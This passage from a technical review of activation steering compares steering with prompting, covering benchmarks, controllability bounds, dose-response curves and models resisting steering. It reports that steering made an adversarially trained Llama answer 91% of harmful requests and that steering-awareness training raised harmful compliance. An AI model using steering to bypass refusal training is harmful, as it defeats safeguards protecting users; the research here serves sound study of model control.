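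What the theorem does support is a warning about safety tests. If a steering vector makes a model answer harmful requests, that alone is no evidence that a user could achieve the same by typing. The adversarially trained Llama 3 8B resisted the "Here" trick completely but answered 91% of the requests under steering. (One failed trick doesn't show that every prompt would fail.)

### Prompts as evidence, steering as a prior

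If prompts and vectors can produce the same behavior through different activations, one may be able to describe both by their effect on the behavior alone. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, do this with Bayesian inference. They treat the model as having some degree of belief in a concept, for instance that it is supposed to answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior, the belief that the model starts from before any evidence. On the scale of log-odds the two simply add:

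$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $o$ is the odds of the concept against its absence, $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is the starting log-odds. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much a unit of steering and a unit of evidence are worth. The exponent, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less than the one before. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the one in the attention bound.)

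The formula shows how steering strength trades off against the number of examples in the prompt. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when $\sqrt N = 4$, so the concept becomes as likely as not after 16 examples. At a steering strength of 1 it takes 9 examples, at a strength of 2 it takes 4, and at a strength of −2 it takes 36. With 9 examples in the prompt, raising the strength from 0 to 2 increases the probability of the behavior from 27% to 73%.

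Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants to Llama 3.1 8B on five personas, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would agree with a statement. They varied the steering strength and put up to 128 examples in the prompt. For strengths they had left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which behavior flips, with a correlation of 0.97.

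That is an impressive fit for four constants, but it describes averages over many questions. Controllability concerns individual starting states, and an average can follow a smooth curve even when the effect varies widely between prompts. The account also covers only two-valued concepts and vectors computed by difference in means. It fails when the steering strength is too large, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

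Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples can't be equivalent, because steering produces activations that no set of examples reproduces. Their claim is about activations, whereas the other paper's is about a single output, the probability of "yes". Many different activations can produce the same output, so the two papers disagree less than the objection suggests.

### Scoring the two on one benchmark

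Prompting and steering may not work equally well in practice, even though they have equal roles in the formula. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared them in *AXBENCH* (January 2025), using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A model had to work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any one gets zero overall. For steering, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, then scored that strength on the other half.

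| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small add-on to the weights) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

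A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many directions, which researchers label and can use as steering vectors. On the small model, the best trained vector performed nearly as well as prompting. On the larger model, prompting worked much better than it had on the small one, while steering barely improved. Steering can put a model into states that no prompt reaches and still be worse than prompting at producing the text people want.

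Later work has raised the steering scores. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained vectors with a preference-based objective and substantially narrowed the gap to prompting on models of up to 27 billion parameters. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes part of the weak result for sparse autoencoders to a poor choice of features. A better selection rule nearly tripled their scores, which at one of two layers were the highest of any activation-based method. Even tripled, the original scores would be at most about half of what prompting achieved on the 9B model.

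The title of *Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The paper tries 20 strengths for each feature and looks for the highest rating, but uses the average rating for prompting because prompting has nothing to tune. This is a sensible way to measure what steering can reach, but in everyday use someone would have to know the right strength beforehand.

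The prompting baseline has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used prompts averaging 93 tokens and measured 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, almost exactly the original score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) found that a small trained module called a shift adapter steers Gemma 2 2B nearly as well as LoRA on the same 500 concepts. Since LoRA had come close to prompting on that model, the original verdict now looks too harsh for trained methods on small models, though it still holds for plain difference in means. The benchmark scores only single replies of up to 128 tokens, so it does not measure whether prompting or steering holds up better over many turns.

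### A test for controllability

You can't tell from a mean score which outputs are reachable from which prompts. A method that averages 0.5 may do moderately well on every prompt, or perfectly on some and not at all on others. In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues released the GenCtrl toolkit with Apple. It estimates reachable and controllable sets directly, for any model, without access to the model's internals.

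One approach treats a dialogue as the control process, with the user's messages as the input and a score of the reply, such as its formality from 0 to 1, as the output. Replies consist of discrete tokens, so the possible scores form a countable set, and it makes little sense to ask for a formality of exactly one third. The scale is therefore divided into $N$ bins, and the goal is to find which ones the model can reach. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formality scale has 10 bins.

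To estimate the reachable set from one starting state, one draws inputs at random from a stated distribution, runs the dialogue each time, and records where the reply lands. Bins that come up with a probability below some threshold $p$ don't count. A bin with a probability of at least $p$ escapes all $m$ samples with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance that any of the $N$ bins escapes is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

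$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and at least $N$ samples in any case. With 10 bins and $p = \delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma3-4B, with 10,000 replies standing in for the truth. About 40 samples would have sufficed there, so the bound is cautious but not absurdly so.

Controllability requires many starting states. The α-controllable set contains every bin that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting states can reach. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a bin qualifies if 90% of starting states reach it. To estimate this set, one samples $k$ starting states, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps the bins that appear in all of them. The danger is that a bin survives by luck. If fewer than 90% of starting states reach it, it appears in all $k$ sets with probability below $0.9^k$. Markov's inequality (the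 chance that a nonnegative quantity exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most its mean divided by $\epsilon$) then gives

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated amount of wrongly included bins and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding it. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 56.9, which means 57 starting states.

It would be a mistake to multiply 57 by 104 and call the result 95% confidence. At 104 samples, each reachable set has up to a 5% chance of missing a bin, and a bin missing from one set drops out of the intersection. The chance that all 57 sets are complete could be as low as $0.95^{57}$, about 5%. The guaranteed joint confidence is

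$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$$

where $\delta_R$ is the error allowed for each reachable set. To bring the product up to 0.95, $\delta_R$ has to be much smaller than 0.05, so each starting state needs more samples. One combination that works is 61 starting states with 203 samples each. That makes 12,383 dialogues instead of 5,928.

The test needs many samples to detect rare outputs. For a toxicity example with 8 bins, $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.001$, Cheng and colleagues state 2,204 samples, but their formula gives 5,073. The smaller figure results from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. Anyone using the test to rule out rare, dangerous replies should use the larger number.

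### How controllable is formality?

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for a story with a given percentage of formality. Another model wrote the opening line of each conversation. When a reply missed the target, the user's next message said whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured scores. Each conversation lasted up to five turns.

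Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole scale from at least 90% of starting states, while SmolLM3-3B could not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09.

The models often overshot the target even after they were told the exact size of their error. In one conversation, the user asked Qwen3-4B for 96.31% and got 99.72%. The next three attempts scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, and the fifth was identical to the second. The miss is within the test's tolerance, but exact feedback barely reduced it. Besides the error, a feedback loop needs a rule for turning it into a correction of the right size, and the prompt didn't supply one.

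Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality scale kept rising with size, but most of the improvement in calibration came among the smaller models. Without examples, even the 14B model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for picking a formality at random.

Results on one task were a poor guide to results on the next. Qwen3-4B did best on formality, but when asked for a certain average word length, it could reach only 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B and 18% for SmolLM3-3B. Full coverage also did not ensure good calibration. Two image generators produced every level of color saturation, but the level they produced had almost no correlation with the level requested. SmolLM3-3B, asked for an odd or even number, was right most of the time on average but still failed the controllability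 test because it went wrong from too many starting states.

These verdicts depend on which inputs the experimenters sampled. "Not controllable" means that the prompt template rarely or never produced outputs in some bin. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input does lead to the extremes of the formality scale. Bhargava and colleagues had searched for the best possible prompt, however strange, which is closer to what an attacker would do. GenCtrl samples ordinary requests, so it measures what an ordinary user can expect. A model can easily pass a test that searches for the best prompt and fail one that samples ordinary requests.

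### The same test with activations as the input

All of GenCtrl's experiments used prompts, so the formality results are not evidence for or against steering vectors. The two bounds hold for any input, and Cheng and colleagues name activation steering as one kind of input.

To run the test on steering, one would replace the random requests with random steering strengths and generate a full reply for each. The starting states would be prompts from the intended use, and each finished reply would be scored. A projection or probe score would be unsuitable because steering changes those by construction. The test would take 12,383 replies per behavior, which is a modest amount of compute for a small model.

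If the range of strengths is too wide, the test can miss outputs that steering can reach. Suppose strengths are drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, and moderately formal replies appear only between 4.0 and 4.2. That bin then has a probability of 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05, so the test may report it as unreachable even though someone adjusting the strength by hand could find it. Lowering the threshold $p$ to 0.02 would fix this, but it raises the number of samples for a single starting state from 104 to 263. Narrowing the range would also work, but the range has to be fixed before the test.

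The test also has to measure whether replies are coherent, or it will count incoherent ones as successes. Adding this measurement doubles the number of bins from 10 to 20 but raises the samples needed per starting state only from 104 to 117. A bin would count as controllable if 90% of prompts can reach that level of the behavior in a coherent reply. Testing prompting with the same bins and starting states would allow a comparison with steering that mean scores can't provide.

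Ordinary steering uses one strength for all prompts, and the test could be extended to match it more closely. GenCtrl's algorithms return every sampled input with its output, so one could search the same data for a single strength that puts the output in the desired bin for 90% of prompts. The published bounds don't cover that stronger claim, and any strength found this way would need to be confirmed on a fresh set of prompts.

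## How the effect changes with strength and with the kind of behavior

The strengths to try when testing whether steering controls a behavior depend on the vector's dose-response curve, which shows how the measured behavior changes as steering strength increases. For most vectors, low strengths barely change the replies, middle strengths produce the behavior in otherwise normal text, and higher strengths make the text incoherent.

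### The working range

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped these curves with 1.4 million steered replies. They steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using difference-in-means vectors at 45 strengths and vectors from linear probes at 18. A judge model labeled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful (the concept appears in a coherent answer) or over-steered (the answer is no longer coherent). Human annotators mostly agreed with its labels. As the strength increased, under-steering fell steadily, over-steering rose steadily, and success rose and then fell.

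Steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of replies, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures include every strength tested, many of them far too weak or too strong, so a vector at a well-chosen strength should do better.

Steering strength has no fixed unit, so a "safe" strength in one paper does not transfer to another. On two of the models, probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors to have a similar effect. Human raters in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) found text clear up to a strength of about 0.15, whereas Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, saw substantial damage only above 2.

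*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of the range tested. On average, the text stayed fluent up to about 0.4 of that range and collapsed beyond it. The target concept also appeared most often at about 0.4, so steering had its strongest effect close to the point where the text collapsed.

Feedback control is difficult when a behavior rises and then falls as steering strength increases. When the behavior is too weak, increasing the steering strength reduces the error below the peak but makes it worse above the peak. A controller that measures only the behavior can't determine which side of the peak it is on.

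### Why strong steering breaks the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of the curve with a model simple enough to solve. It has no attention or MLP layers. It turns each context into one vector, computes the next-token scores from that vector linearly, and is assumed to have learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Under these assumptions, adding $s$ times a difference-in-means vector changes the probability of token $z$ from $p(z)$ to

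$$p_s(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{sM(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{sM(z')}}$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the contexts that show the concept, minus its average in the contexts that don't.

A token becomes more likely only as long as its $M$ exceeds the average $M$ under the current probabilities. That average rises with the strength, so it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest $M$. Suppose that two tokens express the concept, one with $M = 2$ and one with $M = 1$, and that all other tokens have $M = 0$:

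| Strength | Token with $M=2$ | Token with $M=1$ | All other tokens | Concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% | over 99% |

The second token's probability peaks at about 32%, near a strength of 2.25, and then declines even though the token expresses the concept. At a strength of 5, the concept is almost certain to appear, but a model that draws the same token 94% of the time will write repetitive text. The peak also moves because the tokens' starting probabilities depend on the prompt, so even this simple model has no single best strength for all prompts.

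Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate how much steering raises the model's average loss when it predicts ordinary text. Near zero strength, the increase is proportional to the square of the strength, so halving the strength quarters the increase. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss. For real transformers, they prove that at very large strengths the next-token probabilities depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt, and the loss levels off.

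Experiments on eleven language models largely fit the theory. As steering strength increased, the probability of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, and the share of replies showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred at strengths where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens.

An S-shaped curve is compatible with the rise and fall that Fan and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked a judge only whether the concept was present, and a string of joyful words can pass that test. Fan and colleagues also required a coherent answer.

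### Fifty behaviors on one model

Bas and Novak compared steering across 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (November 2025). The behaviors covered personality traits, persona archetypes (such as pirates), misalignment (such as deception), style cues (such as capital letters) and public figures (such as Marie Curie). For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

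As steering strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted baselines.

Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and 71.3 on misalignment behaviors, in each case two or three points higher than prompting the same model. But prompting did much better on persona archetypes (88.7, against 67.1 for steering) and public figures (89.1, against 51.4). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

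The explanation is plausible, but their own sweep over strengths gives a different ranking. In the sweep, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviors peaked lower and declined earlier. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both. The largest gain over prompting, more than 60 points on the hallucination score, is also hard to interpret. A model whose text is breaking down will probably make more false statements, so some of that gain may come from degraded text.

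It would save a lot of work if one could predict which vectors will succeed before generating any text. Bas and Novak tested whether a larger separation between the positive and negative examples goes with higher trait scores. Across the 50 behaviors, the correlation was −0.045, so separation had no predictive value. (They describe the separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another, which makes it less clear what failed.)

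Two other papers had more success with measures of this kind. *Predictable Steering* (2026) uses the discriminability index $d'$, which measures how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering direction. In its standard form, $d'$ is the distance between the means divided by the spread around them, so it can be small even when the means are far apart if the two sets overlap heavily. On five multiple-choice datasets, $d'$ identified the best layer of Gemma 2 9B to steer.

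*The Geometric Canary* (2026) tested 35 to 69 embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and found that the stability of their geometry predicted how steerable they were, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. This worked only when the stability measure used the task's labels; without them, the correlation on real-world tasks was about 0.10. Neither paper tests long written replies, so Bas and Novak's negative result may still hold for those.

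### From a general aim to an exact word

Behaviors also differ in how specific they are. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests related behaviors at three levels. Level 1 defines what to express, such as personal autonomy. Level 2 defines how to express it, for instance by describing decisions as self-made. Level 3 requires specific text, such as the word "self-authored". Each level covers eight concepts in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features.

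As in *AXBENCH*, a judge scored each reply for the concept, the instruction and fluency, but here each score ranged from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic mean of these three scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the domains. Xu and colleagues chose the steering strength using separate validation questions.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
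| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Preference-trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |

At level 1, both kinds of vector match prompting. At level 3, difference-in-means vectors do no better than no steering. The trained vectors keep part of their effect on Gemma, but score only about 1.0 on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the strength doesn't fix this, because the concept score often stays low even as the rest of the reply gets worse.

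The model can produce these words, since it does so when a prompt asks for them. Ordinary steering probably fails because it adds the same push at every token. That suits a quality that runs through the whole reply, but an exact phrase has to appear only at one suitable point.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern. With difference-in-means vectors on Gemma 2 2B, steering succeeded in 12% of replies for surface features such as emojis or uppercase text, 30% for habits such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics. In SteerEval, though, difference in means scored 2.98 on general language features such as redundancy, close to its 3.10 on general personality aims. How exact the request is seems to matter more than whether it concerns style or personality.

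### One vector, four behaviors

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a counterexample to each of two ideas behind the common picture of a steering vector as a dial, where the direction selects the behavior and the strength sets the amount. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic stated both ideas in a 2024 research update. The first, "intensity as scaling," is that more of a feature corresponds to a longer vector in the same direction. The second, "composition as addition," is that the sum of two features' vectors represents both features together.

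In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector $v$ that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write replies with negative sentiment. At strength $\alpha_1$ the vector steers only for the first task, at $\alpha_2$ only for the second, and so on. Changing the strength from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$ therefore replaces the first behavior with the second, rather than making the first stronger or weaker.

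In a linear model, doubling the strength of a steering vector would double every effect, so one vector could not produce different behaviors at different strengths. In a real network, the activations follow a curve as the strength changes, and that curve can pass through several regions that produce different behaviors. Gradient descent can find a vector whose curve passes through four chosen regions.

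In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but adding them together steers the model toward a third, unrelated task. If this happened with vectors in practical use, testing each vector separately would not detect it.

Hewitt optimized these vectors to misbehave, so one could object that difference-in-means vectors, which come from the model's own activations, may be more natural. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, that vectors learned by gradient descent generally steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it formally. The reply is fair, but the experiments show only that such vectors exist, not how often ordinary methods produce them.

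The effect of an ordinary steering vector often grows with its strength over a limited range. Braun and colleagues found that sentiment in summaries by Llama 8B rose steadily with strength, and that topical focus rose steadily up to a strength of 2. Even within that range, equal increases in strength didn't have equal effects. In a test on Llama 1B, average sentiment was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2, so the second increase raised sentiment about twice as much as the first.

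Hewitt also accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well and that some directions may really be linear. So it is reasonable to hypothesize that a given vector works like a dial, but the hypothesis needs testing at every strength and in every combination someone plans to use.

Successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents the intended concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. The feature matching the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoder or its labels may explain some of the mismatch, but the result doesn't support the idea that each vector isolates one concept.

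### Predicting success from the first tokens

Vector separation failed as a predictor in the 50-behavior study, but the model's activations during steering are useful for predicting the result. Fan and colleagues steered the model for a few tokens, then ran it on the same text without steering and compared the activations at several layers and at four of the first six generated tokens. They gave features of the differences to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which predicted whether the full reply would be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

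They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three outcomes equally. A perfect score is 1. For difference-in-means vectors, the score was about 0.8 on new prompts with familiar concepts and about 0.72 on 30 concepts left out of the training data. For probe vectors, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 on familiar concepts and from 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones.

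The classifier caught 87% to 93% of over-steered replies, which makes it a good early warning of collapse. It was less reliable on successful replies, misclassifying 20% to 37% of them as under-steered. Features from the first two tokens accounted for more than three quarters of the total feature importance. The direction in which the activations moved was more informative than the distance.

The classifier also reduces the computation needed to find a good strength. Fan and colleagues ranked all candidate strengths by predicted success and generated full replies for at most the top 20, stopping at the first that worked. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying all of them, while generating 11% as many tokens. A judge must still check the finished replies, so the procedure is better suited to tuning steering than to running it unattended.

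The range of usable strengths varied greatly between concepts. Some went from no effect to incoherence with a small increase in strength, while others had a wide range. The range varied less between prompts, which makes it easier to set one strength per concept. However, Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from the observation that the same vector can work on one sample and fail on another.

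We would expect this kind of variation from a local effect. In the linear model of the layers, changing the concept, prompt or language model changes the gain of a push. That gain is the slope at one point, and we can infer little from it about how far the slope continues. Comparing two settings at a single strength can mislead for the same reason. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that a ratio of effects at one strength doesn't determine the whole curve.

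### Measuring damage to written answers

A multiple-choice test may need only one token from the model, so it can miss repetition, invented facts and replies that drift off the question. It can also overstate the intended effect. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) describes an evaluation by Pres and colleagues that added meaningful baselines and standardized comparisons between behaviors. The evaluation found difference-in-means steering less effective than earlier reports had suggested.

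Braun and colleagues steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. As steering grew stronger, the models first invented facts that fitted the steering direction, such as happy events that were not in the source. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the direction. Both problems appeared at higher strengths in larger models.

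Fluency measures are poorly suited to detecting the first stage, because a reply can invent an event and still be well written. The fluency judge in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* is given the output without the prompt, so it cannot check whether a reply is faithful to a source. Its threshold of 0.4 therefore marks a limit for readable text, and factual errors may begin earlier.

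Among Braun and colleagues' measures of the text itself, the share of distinct word pairs in a summary was the most sensitive to moderate damage. They also compared each summary with a human-written reference, which can reveal lost content, but they warn that automatic scores may miss subtle inventions. The direct remedy is to check each claim in the summary against the source at every steering strength.

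Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the lower strength that most increases the concept's presence without exceeding a limit on added loss. The limit should also cover factual errors and relevance, since loss on ordinary web text doesn't measure whether a reply answers its prompt. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because Braun and colleagues found that it barely affected the quality of summaries. They got the best balance between control and quality by combining prompting with moderate steering.

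Average quality scores can hide failures on particular prompts. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, human ratings of clarity varied considerably, especially at higher steering strengths, partly because of differences between prompts. The model used as a judge gave much more uniform ratings, so a small spread in its scores is weak evidence that steering affects all prompts similarly.

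Questionnaires are also a weak measure when the behavior of interest is an action. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same push at the same strength while four models either answered questions about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed how the models described their own risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed their choices. A vector could therefore make a model describe itself as cautious without making its choices safer.

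## When the model works against the push

A language model generates each new token based on the text so far, including its own output, so it is a feedback system even without an attached controller. If a reply drifts away from the question, later tokens can correct it because the drift is visible in the text. The person steering uses the steering vector as a control input, but it acts as a disturbance to the loop that keeps the reply on topic.

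A toy equation shows what to expect from such a loop. Let $x_t$ measure how far the reply is off topic after $t$ tokens. Suppose that each new token keeps a fraction $a$ of this deviation while steering adds $d$:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + d$$

With $a = 1$ there is no correction, and the deviation grows by $d$ at every token. With $a = 0.8$ and $d = 1$, the deviation levels off at $d/(1-a) = 5$ and fades once the push stops. This kind of correction limits the effect of a constant push but can't remove it while the push continues.

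Evidence that language models correct themselves while generating text is older than steering. Models train on human text but, when generating, continue from their own output, so many researchers expected small errors to compound. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the loss in quality was limited and did not grow with the length of the preceding text, and suggests that the models' ability to recover limited the errors.

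### Correction before any token appears

Some of the resistance arises between layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). When they scaled a layer's contribution up to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. Beyond that, it began to weaken.

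The next layer cancels some directions almost completely and amplifies others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this cancellation may be why steering often needs large strengths, and that vectors along directions the layer does not cancel might work better, but they did not test either idea.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) disturbed early activations in six models and measured the change near the last layer. Small disturbances had little effect. The models were more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as gender or sentiment, than to mixtures of two, but the difference was slight. Their fitted curve implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone for the same effect.

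In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe these stable regions as basins, where later layers pull nearby activations closer together. On their account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin into another, which would explain why weak pushes do so little. In one example, they asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of the reply into the basin for refusals. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens fell into the same basin without further steering. The text a model has already written can therefore sustain the effect of a push as well as undo it.

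### Restarts in the middle of a reply

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for corrections that a reader can see. They gave five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 everyday requests, such as explaining how to organize a closet. At every generated token, they added the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the request, such as one for culinary terms. They excluded features already active in normal answers and abstract features whose influence is hard to spot. For each feature, they chose the strength at which a first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

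A judge model split each reply into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over. It then scored each attempt for answering the question and avoiding the irrelevant topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a proper explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

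McKenzie and colleagues call this recovery endogenous steering resistance, and they count a reply only if the model restarts and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of replies, and each of the other four models did it in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. Steering with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

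The table shows how the rate for Llama 3.3 70B changed under three further conditions.

| Condition, with steering on | Replies with a restart | Replies that restart and improve |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 associated features off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic made restarts four times as common, but about half of them improved the answer, as in every other row. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without raising the success rate.

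McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features by comparing answers matched to their questions with shuffled answers. Switching these features off cut the rate of successful restarts by 27%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not lower it. The features are hard to interpret as an off-topic detector, because eight of them were more active when the text was on topic. A check on 20 new prompts adds little evidence, because the rate fell only from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from 12 replies to 9 with about 240 replies per condition.

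The measure also counts a model as showing no resistance if it drifts back to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge to detect these silent recoveries, but they based no quantitative claims on it because a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to replies that the judge had rated 8 or higher. It is therefore unknown how often these models recover silently.

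The results also don't establish that resistance grows with size, because the study includes only one 70B model, which differs from the others in training as well as scale. The researchers also steered it at 41% of its depth, compared with 48% to 62% for the other models, after finding that this layer gave clearer recoveries. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to correct the push, which could account for part of the gap.

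### Noticing the drift and resisting the push

A restart might mean that the model detects the disturbance in its activations, or only that it responds to its own off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering left on, the same prompts produced restarts in only 2% to 3% of replies, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The 2% to 3% rate is low partly because the test excluded prompts on which the model had corrected itself early. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to hinder restarts.

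It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, because the steering continues. On-topic text might lead to more on-topic text. For 447 episodes, the researchers compared three continuations, all under steering. Starting from nothing, the model scored 8.7 on average. After an on-topic passage as long as the model's own corrected text, it scored 30.4. The text the model had actually produced after its correction scored 54.5. Ordinary on-topic context therefore explains a little under half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5.

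The rest may come from some internal mechanism, or the words of the correction may be a stronger cue than a generic passage. Selection may also make this remainder look larger. If the 447 episodes include only successful restarts, as the definition of the effect implies, the third group contains only continuations that had already gone well, while the second group had no such filter.

Even a model that reliably detects steering doesn't necessarily resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether someone had injected a steering vector. The best one detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and raised no false alarms. They then steered five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the targeted wrong answer more often than before the training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

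One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training itself may also have done damage, since it raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% before any steering. The experiment doesn't rule out that other training could teach models to resist steering, but being able to report steering is clearly not enough to resist it.

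### Protection or interference

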